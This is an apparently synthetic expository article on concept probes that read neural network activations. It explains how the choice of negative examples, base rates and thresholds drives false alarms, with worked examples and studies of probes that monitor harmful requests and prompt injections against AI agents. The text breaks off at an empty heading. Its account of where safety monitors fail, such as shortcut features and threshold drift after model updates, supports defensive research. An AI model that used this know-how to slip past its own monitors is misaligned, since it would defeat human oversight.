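# Negative examples and false positives in probes that read concepts from neural network activations

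## Concept probes and the two ways they err

A concept probe is a small detector that uses a neural network's internal state to determine whether a given concept is present in the input. The concept may be "dog" in a photograph, "ambition" in a sentence, or "request for help with a weapon" in a conversation with a chatbot. Researchers first built such probes for image classifiers in the second half of the 2010s. Google has since added probes to production deployments of its Gemini language models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

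A probe can flag an input that lacks the concept (a false positive) or miss an input that has it (a false negative). How often it makes each error depends partly on the network and partly on the builder's choices, above all which examples to label as *not* the concept.

### Activations

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. The list a layer produces for one input is called an activation. Because its length is fixed, one can treat it as a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

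A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a separate activation for each token at each layer. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports most of its results on Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so a paragraph of 100 tokens yields 3,200 activations. To represent the paragraph as a single vector, a researcher has to choose a layer and a way to reduce its 100 activations to one. Abdelwahab and colleagues tried both the last token's activation, which can carry information about everything before it, and the average over all tokens. In an image network, the numbers at a layer form a stack of grids, which the researcher either flattens into one long vector or averages over positions.

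### From labelled examples to a score

Researchers usually cannot read a concept from an activation by looking at its numbers, so the standard approach is to fit a linear classifier to them. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, called these classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because they measure the network without changing it. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, probes trained to predict the category of a photograph were wrong 94% of the time after the first block of layers and 31% of the time after the last.

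To build a probe for a single concept, a researcher collects positive examples, which have the concept, and negative examples, which lack it. She runs all of them through the network and records the activation h that each produces at the chosen layer. She then fits a vector of weights w, one weight for each entry of h, and a single number b, so that the score

score = w·h + b

comes out above zero for the positives and below zero for the negatives. The dot product w·h multiplies each entry of the activation by its weight and adds up the results. With an activation of (2, −1), weights of (0.5, 1) and b = 0.2, the score is 1 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.2. Geometrically, the points with a score of exactly zero form a flat surface that cuts the activation space in two, and w points at right angles to that surface, towards the positives.

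The usual fitting method is logistic regression, which maps the score to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(score) = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts w and b to minimize a total penalty. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) gives this penalty as the average of −log σ(score) over the positives plus the average of −log(1 − σ(score)) over the negatives, so a confident mistake adds a large penalty and a confident correct answer adds almost none.

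The probe flags an input when its score reaches a threshold T, which need not be zero. In the example above, the same probe, given the same activation, flags the input at a threshold of 0 but not at 0.5.

The "ambition" probe of Abdelwahab and colleagues illustrates the procedure. In one positive example, a speaker says he aims to reach a million followers this year. The paired negative example has a similar sentence structure, but the speaker says only that the followers need to see something. The researchers trained probes at every layer on several thousand such examples and treated a sigmoid output above 0.5 (a score above zero) as indicating the concept. When they applied a probe word by word to a longer story, its output rose above 0.5 where the newest words implied ambition and fell again where the story moved on.

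To say that this probe "detects" ambition means only that its score separates new examples that somebody labelled ambitious from new examples that somebody labelled otherwise. Success on the training examples is not enough. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes for 148 visual concepts on 50 positive and 50 negative images each, and every probe classified its own training images perfectly. When there are far more dimensions than examples, some surface nearly always divides the two groups, whether or not it has anything to do with the concept. Only examples held back from training can distinguish these cases, and even they only test the probe against the labels. They don't show whether the network uses the concept to produce its output. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount how researchers between 2016 and 2019 catalogued many kinds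 of information that probes could extract from activations, and they urge care about what to infer from the presence of information in a network.

### Concept activation vectors and random negatives

Contrasting a concept with randomly chosen examples goes back to *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018). They wanted to explain the decisions of image classifiers in terms a person would use, such as whether stripes matter when a network labels a picture "zebra". An analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random photographs, then trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary is called the concept activation vector (CAV), and it is the direction of w in the notation above.

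Kim and colleagues used the vector to measure a concept's influence on the network's output. For each zebra picture, they calculated whether moving the activation slightly in the "striped" direction would raise the network's score for "zebra", and they reported the share of pictures for which it would. Random negatives suited this purpose well because they need no labeling and work for any concept. In one test, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that the network associated dumbbells with arms.

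They also saw a danger in the method, because a random set of images labelled as a concept still yields a CAV. To guard against this, they repeated the training, typically 500 times, against fresh random batches and discarded any concept whose measured influence did not differ consistently from the neutral value of one half. For example, the test removed a spurious result at one layer that had made "dotted" look important for zebras.

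That safeguard is sound for questions of influence, but it was not meant to count false alarms. The influence measure uses only the direction w, without b or the threshold, so it does not depend on how many unstriped pictures would score as striped. That number does matter for a monitor, which has to flag or pass each input. There were also signs that a CAV can pick up more than the concept it is named after. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest, probably because of the suits and ties in the CEO photographs. For finer distinctions they proposed relative CAVs, which use related concepts as the negatives, such as dotted and meshed textures for "striped".

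Some later researchers keep the labelled sets but use them differently, and others use no labelled sets. A *trained classifier*, such as logistic regression, searches for the weights that best separate positives from negatives. A *centroid* detector compares averages. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) analyses logistic regression alongside a version of the centroid detector whose direction is the mean activation of the positives minus the mean activation of the negatives. A *lens* applies a fixed map from an intermediate activation to scores over the language model's vocabulary, which show how highly a word such as "weapon" ranks.

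### Error rates, and what happens when the concept is rare

All three kinds of detector compare a score with a threshold, and the same few measures describe their mistakes. The false-positive rate is the share of inputs *without* the concept that the probe flags. The false-negative rate is the share of inputs *with* the concept that it misses, and recall is one minus that. Precision is the share of *flagged* inputs that have the concept. A person who reviews a probe's alarms sees its precision, but a test report is more likely to give the other rates.

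Suppose 100,000 inputs pass through a monitor and 100 of them have the concept. The probe has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The probe's precision is 90/1,089, or about 8%. About eleven of every twelve alarms are false, even though the probe correctly classifies 99% of the inputs without the concept.

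The general formula shows where the trouble comes from. Write π for the base rate, the share of all inputs that have the concept. Then

precision = (recall × π) / (recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)).

When π is small, the second term in the denominator dominates. In the example, perfect recall would raise precision to only 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. For rare concepts, most of the possible gain in precision therefore comes from reducing false positives on inputs that lack the concept.

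Balanced test sets hide this. If half the test inputs have the concept, the same probe with the same error rates has a precision of 99%. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example with 20 cases. A classifier with a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.4 has a precision of 0.6 when ten of the cases are positive and 0.33 when five are, but its accuracy is 0.6 both times.

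Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting misconduct by language models, tries to guard against it by calculating precision at an assumed base rate of 8%. The benchmark counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of the bad cases and has a precision of at least 70%. At a base rate of 8%, a monitor that misses 25% of the bad cases can have a false-positive rate of at most about 2.8%. At the base rate of one in a thousand used above, the limit would be about 0.03%. The 8% is a stand-in taken from the rate of malicious requests by users, because nobody has a good figure for how often the models misbehave.

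### What AUROC leaves out

Papers on probes most often report a different metric, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Because the AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it is convenient for comparing probes but a poor guide to how often a particular probe raises false alarms.

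Suppose a probe scores 95% of negatives below every positive and the other 5% above every positive. Its AUROC is high, at 0.95, but any threshold low enough to catch even one positive also flags at least 5% of the negatives, or about 5,000 false alarms in the stream of 100,000. The AUROC averages over all pairs of one positive and one negative, and most of those pairs involve negatives that score far from the threshold.

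Real monitors show a similar gap. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested whether probes could predict when an AI agent would follow instructions that an attacker had planted in the text it was reading. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with its threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm budget, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. Two other probes in the same experiment had thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms, but gave 18.7% and 20.0%. The sample is small, and Gao classes the result as insufficiently supported because the plan called for at least 40 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. On two other tasks, monitors that combined activations with the visible text did much better, with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, but their detection rates at the 5% setting were still only 64% and 72%.

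A probe's false positive rate per score can be much lower than its rate per conversation or per task, so the first can't replace the second. If a probe scores a safe task ten times, and each score has an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

### Three separate questions

A good test result may not settle whether the activation contains information about the concept at all, whether the probe reads that information or something else, or whether the threshold will work on new data.

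Alain and Bengio point out that a network adds no information to its input. If a photograph contains a lion, that information is already in the raw pixels. Later layers can rearrange the information until a linear classifier can use it, and this is all that a linear probe measures. A failed probe may mean that the concept is absent from the activation, or that the network encodes it in a non-linear way. A successful probe does not establish that the network *learned* the concept, because in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, random, untrained layers reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

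Even when the activations contain the information, the probe may rely on a shortcut, a feature that happens to occur with the concept in the training examples. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues consider this failure harder to notice because accuracy can stay high, whereas a probe that finds no usable information performs badly.

A probe that reads the right information can still flag too many or too few inputs if its threshold is wrong. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying language model with another public version without changing the probe or threshold. They ran two sets of nine comparisons. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight comparisons in the first set; in the second, it at least doubled in two and fell by half or more in one. The largest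 rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons, because an update that shifts all the scores together can push harmless prompts over the threshold without changing the order of the scores. In the stream of 100,000 inputs, the largest rise would increase false alarms from about 1,000 to about 15,100, and precision would be below 1% even if the probe caught all 100 target inputs.

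## How the negative examples define what a probe detects

Suppose a builder trains a probe with requests for help making a pathogen as the positive examples and recipes as the negatives. The probe can separate the two sets by detecting biology in general, because none of the recipes is about biology. It can also use any other feature that differs between the sets. A trained classifier estimates how much more common an activation is among the positives than among the negatives, so changing the negatives changes the probe even when the network and the positives stay the same.

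### The score as a ratio of densities

Write p₁(h) for the density of the positives at activation h, meaning how thickly they cluster around that point, and p₀(h) for the density of the negatives. With n₁ positives and n₀ negatives, the fraction of positives among the training examples near h is

q = n₁p₁(h) / (n₁p₁(h) + n₀p₀(h)).

Suppose a fraction q of these nearby examples are positive and the classifier gives them all the same output s. Their average logistic penalty is −q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s). Its slope, −q/s + (1 − q)/(1 − s), is zero when s = q, so the best output is the fraction of positives. *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (2015) proves the same result for squared error, and adds that several other common penalties, including the logistic one, lead to an output that rises with p₁/p₀.

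Undoing the sigmoid turns q back into a score:

score = log(n₁/n₀) + log(p₁(h)/p₀(h)).

*Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) splits the score in the same way. The first term depends only on the number of examples of each kind, and is zero when the two sets are the same size. The second term contains everything about content, and depends on the negatives as much as the positives. A linear probe can match the ratio exactly only in special cases, such as when the positives and negatives form two bell-shaped clouds with the same shape and spread, but training pushes it towards the ratio in every case.

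The choice of negatives can greatly change a probe's output for the same text. Suppose that of 100 positives, 90 mention microbes and 95 ask for instructions, while of 100 random texts used as negatives, 1 mentions microbes and 20 ask for instructions. A summary of a virology lecture mentions microbes but doesn't ask for anything. If the two features are independent within each set, the mention of microbes multiplies the odds of the concept by 90/1 = 90, and the lack of a request multiplies them by 5/80 = 1/16. The odds are then about 5.6 to 1, which gives an output of 0.85. If the random texts are replaced with texts that mention microbes as often as the positives do, but ask for instructions as rarely as the random texts did, the mention of microbes multiplies the odds by only 90/90 = 1. The odds for the same summary are then 1 to 16, which gives an output of 0.06.

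The general version splits the activation into topic, t, and everything else, c:

log p₁(t, c)/p₀(t, c) = log p₁(t)/p₀(t) + log p₁(c | t)/p₀(c | t).

If the negatives have the same mix of topics as the positives, the topic term is zero for every input, and only differences within a topic affect the ratio. Only the features that the builder has matched cancel out in this way. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected false positives from their image probes that fit this account. Sky seemed to be important to the "building" probe, and the "car" probe was associated with roads and buildings. Photographs of cars contain roads more often than other photographs do, so a road raises the ratio even when there is no car on it.

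Statisticians use this dependence deliberately. In *Noise-contrastive estimation*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010) fitted statistical models by training a logistic regression to tell real data from artificial noise. Because the analyst knows the density of the noise, a good estimate of the ratio between the data and noise densities also gives the density of the data. *Pitfalls of Gaussians as a noise distribution in NCE* (2022) calls the choice of noise the method's most significant "hyperparameter" (a setting the analyst picks before training). People who build concept probes seldom know the density of their negatives and aren't trying to recover the density of the positives, so the theorems don't carry over directly. But they also have to choose what to contrast the positives with, and they often do so without noticing.

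### Random, matched and near-miss negatives

A *random negative* comes from general data, and nobody has checked how much it resembles the positives. A *matched negative* lacks the concept but shares the topic, wording, format or position of the positives. A *near-miss negative* shows a different but closely related concept. A *clean twin* is a matched negative made by removing only the concept from a positive example.

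For the concept "asks for help making a pathogen", a positive example might be a message that describes a home laboratory and ends by asking how to grow a dangerous bacterium. The table lists four negative examples to compare with it.

| Negative | Kind | What it shares with the positive | What still separates the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cookery text | Random | Very little | Topic, vocabulary, tone, the request |
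| A virology lecture | Matched | Topic and vocabulary | Anything typical of requests |
| A question about how companies make vaccines | Near-miss | Topic and the form of a question | The aim, and words such as "vaccine" |
| The same message without the request | Clean twin | Everything up to the request | The request, the length and the ending |

If the lecture were the only negative, a probe could do very well by detecting any question about biology. The vaccine question makes that shortcut fail, though a probe could still use the word "vaccine" as a sign that a question is harmless. *From "What-If" to "What-Is"* (2026), a study of decoding images from brain scans, describes the same problem with picture captions, where a model can often reject a random caption from coarse information about the scene. Its negative captions therefore keep the scene and change one object, attribute or relation.

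A clean twin still differs from its positive in ways a probe can detect, because removing a passage shortens the text and removes any formatting that came with it. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read. Their clean twin was the same moment in a run of the same task without the attack. It matched the positive's position in the conversation but lacked the distinctive formatted block that the attack puts around its instructions. They therefore added a "harmless look-alike" to the negatives, with the same block around a harmless notice. They also added the attacker's request as plain text to the *positives*, so that a missing block would not mark an example as negative. These changes greatly reduced false alarms in the applications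 they had trained on.

The last of those additions follows from the ratio, which depends on the densities of both the positive and the negative examples. If every positive is a blunt question, bluntness counts as evidence for the concept until the builder adds blunt negatives or roundabout positives. Blunt negatives mainly prevent false positives on other blunt questions, while roundabout positives mainly keep the probe from missing roundabout requests.

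### Texts that mention, deny or quote the concept

Some texts contain words associated with the concept but have no obvious label. For example, a news report might quote a defendant's request for a bacterial culture. A user might write that he isn't asking how to make the bacterium, only how hospitals treat the infection. A laboratory's rules might list the requests that staff must refuse. Mathematics can't determine how a probe should treat these texts, because the ratio depends on the labels and someone has to assign them.

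Whoever defines the concept has to decide, and the right answer depends on the job. If a company wants to find users who are seeking help, the news report is a negative, and a useful one because it shares so much wording with the positives. An investigator searching a mailbox for any trace of such requests would want the same report flagged. Kale and Vishwanath wrote down a rule that text an agent reads through a tool is an injection if it asks the agent to do something other than what its user requested. A line such as "Please bring your laptop to Thursday's workshop" reads like an instruction, but it addresses a human reader, so under their rule it is a negative. They kept such lines out of the training data and counted the false alarms on them separately.

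A builder can also leave doubtful texts out of the training data. Abdelwahab and colleagues, whose probe for "ambition" appeared above, told the language model that wrote their negatives to make them irrelevant to the concept and to avoid showing its opposite. They also told it that the positives for ambition must not convey a lack of ambition. A sentence about a woman who has no wish to win therefore belongs in neither set. The probe will still score such a sentence, but no training example specifies what the score should be.

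Using opposites as negatives causes a different problem. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) used pairs of sentences, written by language models, for 17 concepts. The negative in each pair was supposed to lack the concept. When 31 people rated 180 of the pairs, they judged the negatives valid in at least 76% of ratings for 14 of the concepts, but in only about 63% for "causation" and "deception" and 45% for "moral valence". None of the ten "moral valence" pairs reached a clean consensus, because the negatives were morally bad when they should have been morally neutral.

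A probe trained to distinguish good deeds from bad ones measures which of the two a text resembles. A bus timetable resembles neither, so it may score high or low for reasons unrelated to morality. High accuracy doesn't rule out this problem because, as Henry points out, a probe separates pairs of opposites well. Ten pairs per concept is a small sample, and Henry is a single independent researcher, but the failure is easy to see by reading the sentences.

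### A worked example with two axes

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, one that measures topic (how much the text is about microbes) and one that measures the concept (how much it is a request for help making them). Positives are centred on (4, 2), random negatives on (0, 0) and matched negatives on (4, 0). Within each group, the two numbers vary independently, each with a variance of 1.

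The simplest probe uses the difference between the two means as its direction and puts the threshold midway between them. For clouds of this shape, it is the exact density-ratio classifier, so a logistic regression with plenty of data would find the same boundary.

With random negatives, the direction is (4, 2) − (0, 0) = (4, 2) and the midpoint is (2, 1). The probe flags an input when

4 × topic + 2 × concept > 10.

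Topic gets twice the weight of the concept because it differs twice as much between the two sets. The centre of the matched negatives scores 4 × 4 + 2 × 0 = 16, well above the threshold of 10, even though the concept is absent. Dividing a centre's distance from the threshold by the length of the direction, √(4² + 2²) = 4.47, gives that distance in standard deviations, which the normal distribution converts to an error rate. The positives' centre scores 20, which is 10/4.47 = 2.24 standard deviations above the threshold, so the probe misses 1.3% of them. The matched negatives' centre is 6/4.47 = 1.34 standard deviations above it, so the probe wrongly flags 91% of them.

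With matched negatives, the direction is (4, 2) − (4, 0) = (0, 2) and the midpoint is (4, 1). The direction has no topic component, so the probe flags an input when its concept value is above 1. All three centres are now one standard deviation from the threshold.

| Negatives used in training | Positives missed | Random negatives flagged | Matched negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.3% | 1.3% | 91% |
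| Matched | 16% | 16% | 16% |

The matched negatives remove most of the false alarms on virology texts but cause more on every other topic. Topic was a shortcut, but it was also good evidence, since a text that isn't about microbes is very unlikely to ask for help making one. A probe that ignores topic can't use that evidence to rule out a cooking recipe.

Whether matched negatives are worth using depends on how much of the traffic is on topic. In the earlier stream of 100,000 inputs, 100 have the concept. If 1,000 of the others are on topic, the probe trained on random negatives raises about 2,200 false alarms and catches 99 of the 100, while the probe trained on matched negatives raises about 15,850 and catches 84. The matched probe raises fewer false alarms only if more than about one in six of the harmless inputs is on topic, as might happen at a company that sells software to biologists.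 A builder can also train on a mix of both kinds of negative, so that the probe gives topic some weight, but less than it would with random negatives alone.

The probe trained on random negatives learns a direction that gives too much weight to topic, and raising the threshold doesn't fix the problem. A threshold high enough to cut its false alarms on matched negatives from 91% to 16% would make it miss 54% of the positives.

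This probe would nevertheless score higher in a routine evaluation, which tests each probe on new examples of the kind it was trained on. Its AUROC on that test is 0.999, compared with 0.92 for the probe trained on matched negatives. On matched negatives, the first probe's AUROC falls to 0.74.

The shortcut also causes misses. Suppose some users disguise their requests with euphemisms. These positives keep the concept but have little of the usual vocabulary, so they are centred on (1, 2). The probe trained on random negatives scores this centre at 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8, below its threshold of 10, and misses 67% of these requests. The probe trained on matched negatives misses 16%, the same as before.

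### Negatives that are too close

Matched negatives force a probe to use the concept, but negatives that are even closer to the positives can make it miss many true cases. In the two-axis example, suppose we replace the matched negatives with near misses centred on (4, 1.5), which lie close to the positives on the concept axis. The midpoint threshold on that axis moves up from 1 to 1.75. The probe then misses 40% of the positives and flags 40% of the near misses, though it flags only 4% of ordinary matched negatives. This may be acceptable to a builder who cares most about the border between positives and near misses, but not to one who wants a general detector.

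Work on noise-contrastive estimation describes a similar balance. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) explains that if the noise is too unlike the data, the model can tell them apart without learning much about the data's structure, while noise that is too close to the data from the start can make the task too hard. *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (2022) finds that the best noise has a different distribution from the data, contrary to a common assumption. Both works are about estimating densities, so they support the general idea but don't show how to choose a probe's negatives.

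In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) build steering vectors, which change what a language model writes when added to its activations. To steer a model from "treasury" to "bank", they collect lists of clues that suggest each word without naming it. The lists for both words might contain "money" and "finance", with "teller" only in the bank lists and "bonds" only in the treasury lists. The steering vector is the mean activation for the bank lists minus the mean for the treasury lists. A difference-of-means probe uses the same calculation, so a bad pair of lists would spoil either one.

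Their catalogue of bad pairs includes several kinds of unwanted difference. In *leakage*, the clues include the word itself or a variant of it, such as "teaching" in a list for "teacher", so the contrast can reduce to detecting a string of letters. In a *style mismatch*, one list has only nouns and the other has definitions in prose, so the vector encodes the format. A list can also include clues from another domain, such as clues about railways in the contrast between "airport" and "harbor". Other pairs have too little difference. "Belief" and "trust" are so close in meaning that almost no contrast remains, and vague clues such as "thing" or "place" don't point to either word.

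Wang and colleagues remove such pairs with four filters.

1. A fixed set of rules rejects a pair if a clue leaks the answer, is a near-synonym of either word or is a generic placeholder, or if the lists differ in length by more than two items.
2. The language model GPT-4o checks six points, including whether the shared clues fit both words and whether the lists match in style. It does so three times, and a pair survives only if every check succeeds every time.
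3. A logistic regression tries to tell the activations of the two lists apart. If its AUROC on held-out lists is below 0.70, the pair goes.
4. The last filter merges near-duplicates.

About 130 of every 500 candidate pairs pass all four filters. To see which filters matter, the researchers removed one at a time and had GPT-4o rate, from 0 to 2, how far the steered text moved towards the target word. The rating was 1.28 with all four filters and fell to 0.84 without the separability test, 1.11 without the GPT-4o check, 1.18 without the fixed rules and 1.26 without the merging.

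The large effect of the separability test is a problem for anyone who wants to use it to build a detector. A steering vector needs a strong contrast, so it makes sense to drop pairs that the model barely distinguishes. But a detector will encounter those hard cases in use, so discarding them gives a cleaner training set and an overly favorable evaluation. Separability also doesn't show that the contrast is the intended one, as Henry's good and bad deeds demonstrate.

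Wang and colleagues also report that related words are most useful at a similarity of about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and less useful above and below that. A peak between the extremes was to be expected, because the usefulness ratings came from GPT-4o, on a form that asked for words from the same domain that were not synonyms. The similarity scale is also doubtful. They define similarity as 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of steps between two words in a dictionary network. This formula can give only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, yet they list 0.86 for "belief" and "trust". The general pattern is plausible, but the 0.4 figure is not reliable enough to reuse.

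### Mislabelled negatives

The closest possible negative is one that actually has the concept. Suppose a share ε of the negatives are mislabelled positives, chosen without any pattern. If r is the true ratio p₁/p₀, the classifier now estimates

r / ((1 − ε) + εr).

This ratio still rises with r, so the ranking doesn't change and the AUROC on correctly labelled data need not fall. But the ratio can't exceed 1/ε. If 10% of the negatives are mislabelled and the two sets are the same size, the ideal output never exceeds 10/11, or 0.91, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.95 would flag nothing.

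Labelling errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones. Suppose 20% of the positives present the request as part of a story, and a careless labeller has marked so many similar requests as harmless fiction that they make up 30% of the negatives. The ratio for a fictional framing is then 20/30. Because this is below one, the probe learns to count the framing as evidence against the concept and to miss requests that use it.

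Generated negatives are prone to such errors. *From Activation to Specificity* (2026), a brain-imaging study that generates pictures without a given concept, shows failures in which "sky", "reflection" or "lighting contrast" is still plainly visible. All three are easy to leave in the background of a picture. Labels can also be reversed in large numbers, as in Henry's pairs for "exfiltration" (secretly moving data out of a system), where about 72% had reversed labels before a correction. With that many reversals, the difference of means is 0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44 times the true difference, so it points in the opposite direction. Held-out pairs with the same mistakes wouldn't reveal the problem, because the reversed direction agrees with most of their labels.

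### Writing negatives to a definition

Abdelwahab and colleagues try to address most of these problems before building a probe, using a procedure for making labelled examples that they call "delineation". They drafted a definition of the concept, had a language model generate examples without seeing the definition, and then independently labelled those examples using both the draft and their own intuition. They added any feature they had relied on that the draft didn't mention, and removed features that turned out not to matter. After two or three rounds, they had defined "ambition" as a character's desire to reach a goal, a higher status or a result through effort, skill or courage.

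The researchers used 30,000 short passages from old books in Project Gutenberg, a free online library, as templates so that the examples would match in form. For each template, GPT-4o wrote one text with the concept and one without it, copying the order of subjects and verbs but not the meaning. The setting rotated among sport, politics, music and other fields so that no single setting would be associated with the concept.

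The researchers then used a separate prompt to have GPT-4o label every text again according to the definition, and kept only pairs whose two texts received different labels. They also deleted any pair in which either text named the concept or a close synonym, such as a word beginning with "ambit" or "aspir". This stops the probe from simply detecting keywords, but it also leaves both sets without texts that merely mention ambition, such as an announcement of a lecture on the subject.

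The labels are good but not perfect. Four people labelled 397 examples for "ambition", and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers then dropped the uncertain examples, and GPT-4o's labels matched the human labels on 98% of the remaining 360. The match was 93% for "envy" and 92% for both "investigation" and "democracy", although only one person labelled the examples for the last two. Because the researchers removed the uncertain examples for "ambition" and "envy" before the comparison, those two figures give little evidence about borderline texts, where accurate labels matter most for a monitor.

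Two texts written from the same template have similar grammar, but their subject matter can still differ. One template describes a woman who spends a day and a night baking brown bread. In the positive example of ambition, a woman with mentors in the startup community works day and night on innovative apps. In the negative example, a woman sorts family albums with her niece and cousin. If many pairs are like this one, then for a probe trained on them, startups count as evidence of ambition and family albums count as evidence against it.

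One of the researchers' results suggests that word choice alone predicts much of the label. They averaged the vectors for the individual words in each text, taken before the model had combined them, and trained a probe on the averages. It was right 87% of the time on "ambition", where guessing would be right about half the time. Some of the words that predict the label may be part of the concept, since people with ambitions talk about goals and milestones. The rest only tend to appear alongside it, and a closer set of negatives would have to contain them too.

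## Experiments with random, matched and near-miss negatives

A simple way to check whether shortcuts are enough to do well on a test is to run it on a detector that has no access to the concept. Kale and Vishwanath, discussed above, did this for prompt-injection probes. They gave a logistic regression seven numbers about each moment of an AI agent's work, but no text or activations. Four described the position in the conversation, such as how many messages came before, and three gave the lengths of the prompt and of the material the agent had read. On the usual test, the regression still reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, close to the probes' 0.97 to 1.00.

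### What the injection probes used instead

The experiments used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank, an office workspace, a Slack team and a travel-booking service. In each run, an agent works on a user's task, such as paying a bill, and in some runs a file or email that it opens contains an injection. Kale and Vishwanath collected about 23,000 runs for each of six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Their probes read the activation at the last token before the agent's reply.

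In the usual set-up, the positives are the moments just after an agent has read an injection, and the negatives are the other moments in the same attacked runs. Injections in AgentDojo appear at predictable points and usually make the text longer, so the two sets also differ in position and length. The four position numbers alone gave an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.86. Testing on held-out runs can't expose this problem, because those runs contain the same differences.

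The AUROC of the seven-number regression fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 when the negatives were clean twins, which match the attacks in position. The AUROC of a standard probe, built with an earlier study's recipe, fell to a median of 0.87 across the six models, so the probe had learned something about the injection itself. But at the default threshold of 0.5, it flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes, which share the attacks' formatting.

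The position shortcut explains the alarms on twins, and the formatting shortcut explains the alarms on look-alikes. To check that the twins were fair comparisons, Kale and Vishwanath replayed clean runs with the injections inserted. For the four models they checked, 85 to 89% of the replayed prompts matched the attacked prompts token for token.

### What matched negatives changed

The researchers then added a clean twin, a look-alike and a plain-text version of each attack that used the formatted block, as described earlier, along with all the other moments from the clean runs. The new negatives numbered fewer than 2,000, while each model's training set already had about 12,500 to 18,600.

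The researchers also fitted the standard probe and the new one differently. To separate the effect of the data from that of the fitting method, they trained the new classifier, a regularized logistic regression, on the old data as well. The table gives medians over the six models. In each cell, the first figure is for applications the probe was trained on and the second is for new ones.

| Measure | Standard probe | Logistic regression, standard data | Logistic regression, matched negatives |
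|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, attack against clean twin | 0.87 / 0.90 | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.98 / 0.92 |
| Clean twins flagged | 80% / 70% | 59% / 39% | 17% / 6% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 98% / 94% | 95% / 81% | 11% / 10% |
| Harmless instructions flagged | 90% / 82% | 81% / 58% | 33% / 15% |
| Plain-text attacks flagged | 98% / 95% | 97% / 89% | 96% / 58% |
| Successful attacks flagged | 79% / 80% | 91% / 69% | 95% / 82% |

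The top row of the standard probe's column shows good ranking, but the rows below it show very high false-positive rates. The first section described this gap between AUROC and results at a fixed threshold. All three probes score close to 1.00 on the usual test, so that test doesn't distinguish them.

The middle column shows the effect of improving the fitting method but not the negatives. This change removes some of the alarms on clean twins but almost none on look-alikes in familiar applications. It also accounts for most of the improvement from 79% to 91% on successful attacks, meaning those the agent carried out.

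The right-hand column shows the effect of the matched negatives. In familiar applications, they cut the false-positive rate on twins from 59% to 17% and on look-alikes from 95% to 11%, with the classifier unchanged. The harmless instructions, such as the request to bring a laptop to a workshop, are a harder test because no probe was trained on them. The false-positive rate on these fell by more than half, but the probe still flagged a third of them.

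Recall on plain-text attacks barely changed in familiar applications but fell to 58% in new ones. To test new applications, the researchers trained the probe on two of the four services and tested it on the other two, so both the tools and the tasks were unfamiliar. The probe's scores were lower overall in the new applications, and keeping the threshold at 0.5 accounts for part of the drop in recall. Its AUROC for distinguishing plain-text attacks from their twins was 0.85, higher than the standard probe's 0.78.

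The last row of the table uses a different threshold, which flags 1% of the normal tool outputs (what an agent's tools return to it) in the *training* applications. At this threshold, matched negatives raised the detection of successful attacks in familiar applications from 91% to 95%, but there were only 48 to 163 such attacks per model. When compared on the same attacks with the same classifier using standard data, the gain was clear for only one of the six models. The evidence that matched negatives reduce false alarms is much stronger than the evidence that they improve recall.

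Results in new applications also differed widely between models, which the medians don't show. With each probe's threshold set to flag 5% of clean twins, the standard probe caught 30% of attacks on Gemma-4-31B, and the probe trained with matched negatives caught 82%. On Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, matched negatives lowered the share from 59% to 54%, and on Qwen3.5-9B both probes did badly, at 23% and 31%. Training on three applications instead of two didn't close the gap.

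### Which negatives did the work

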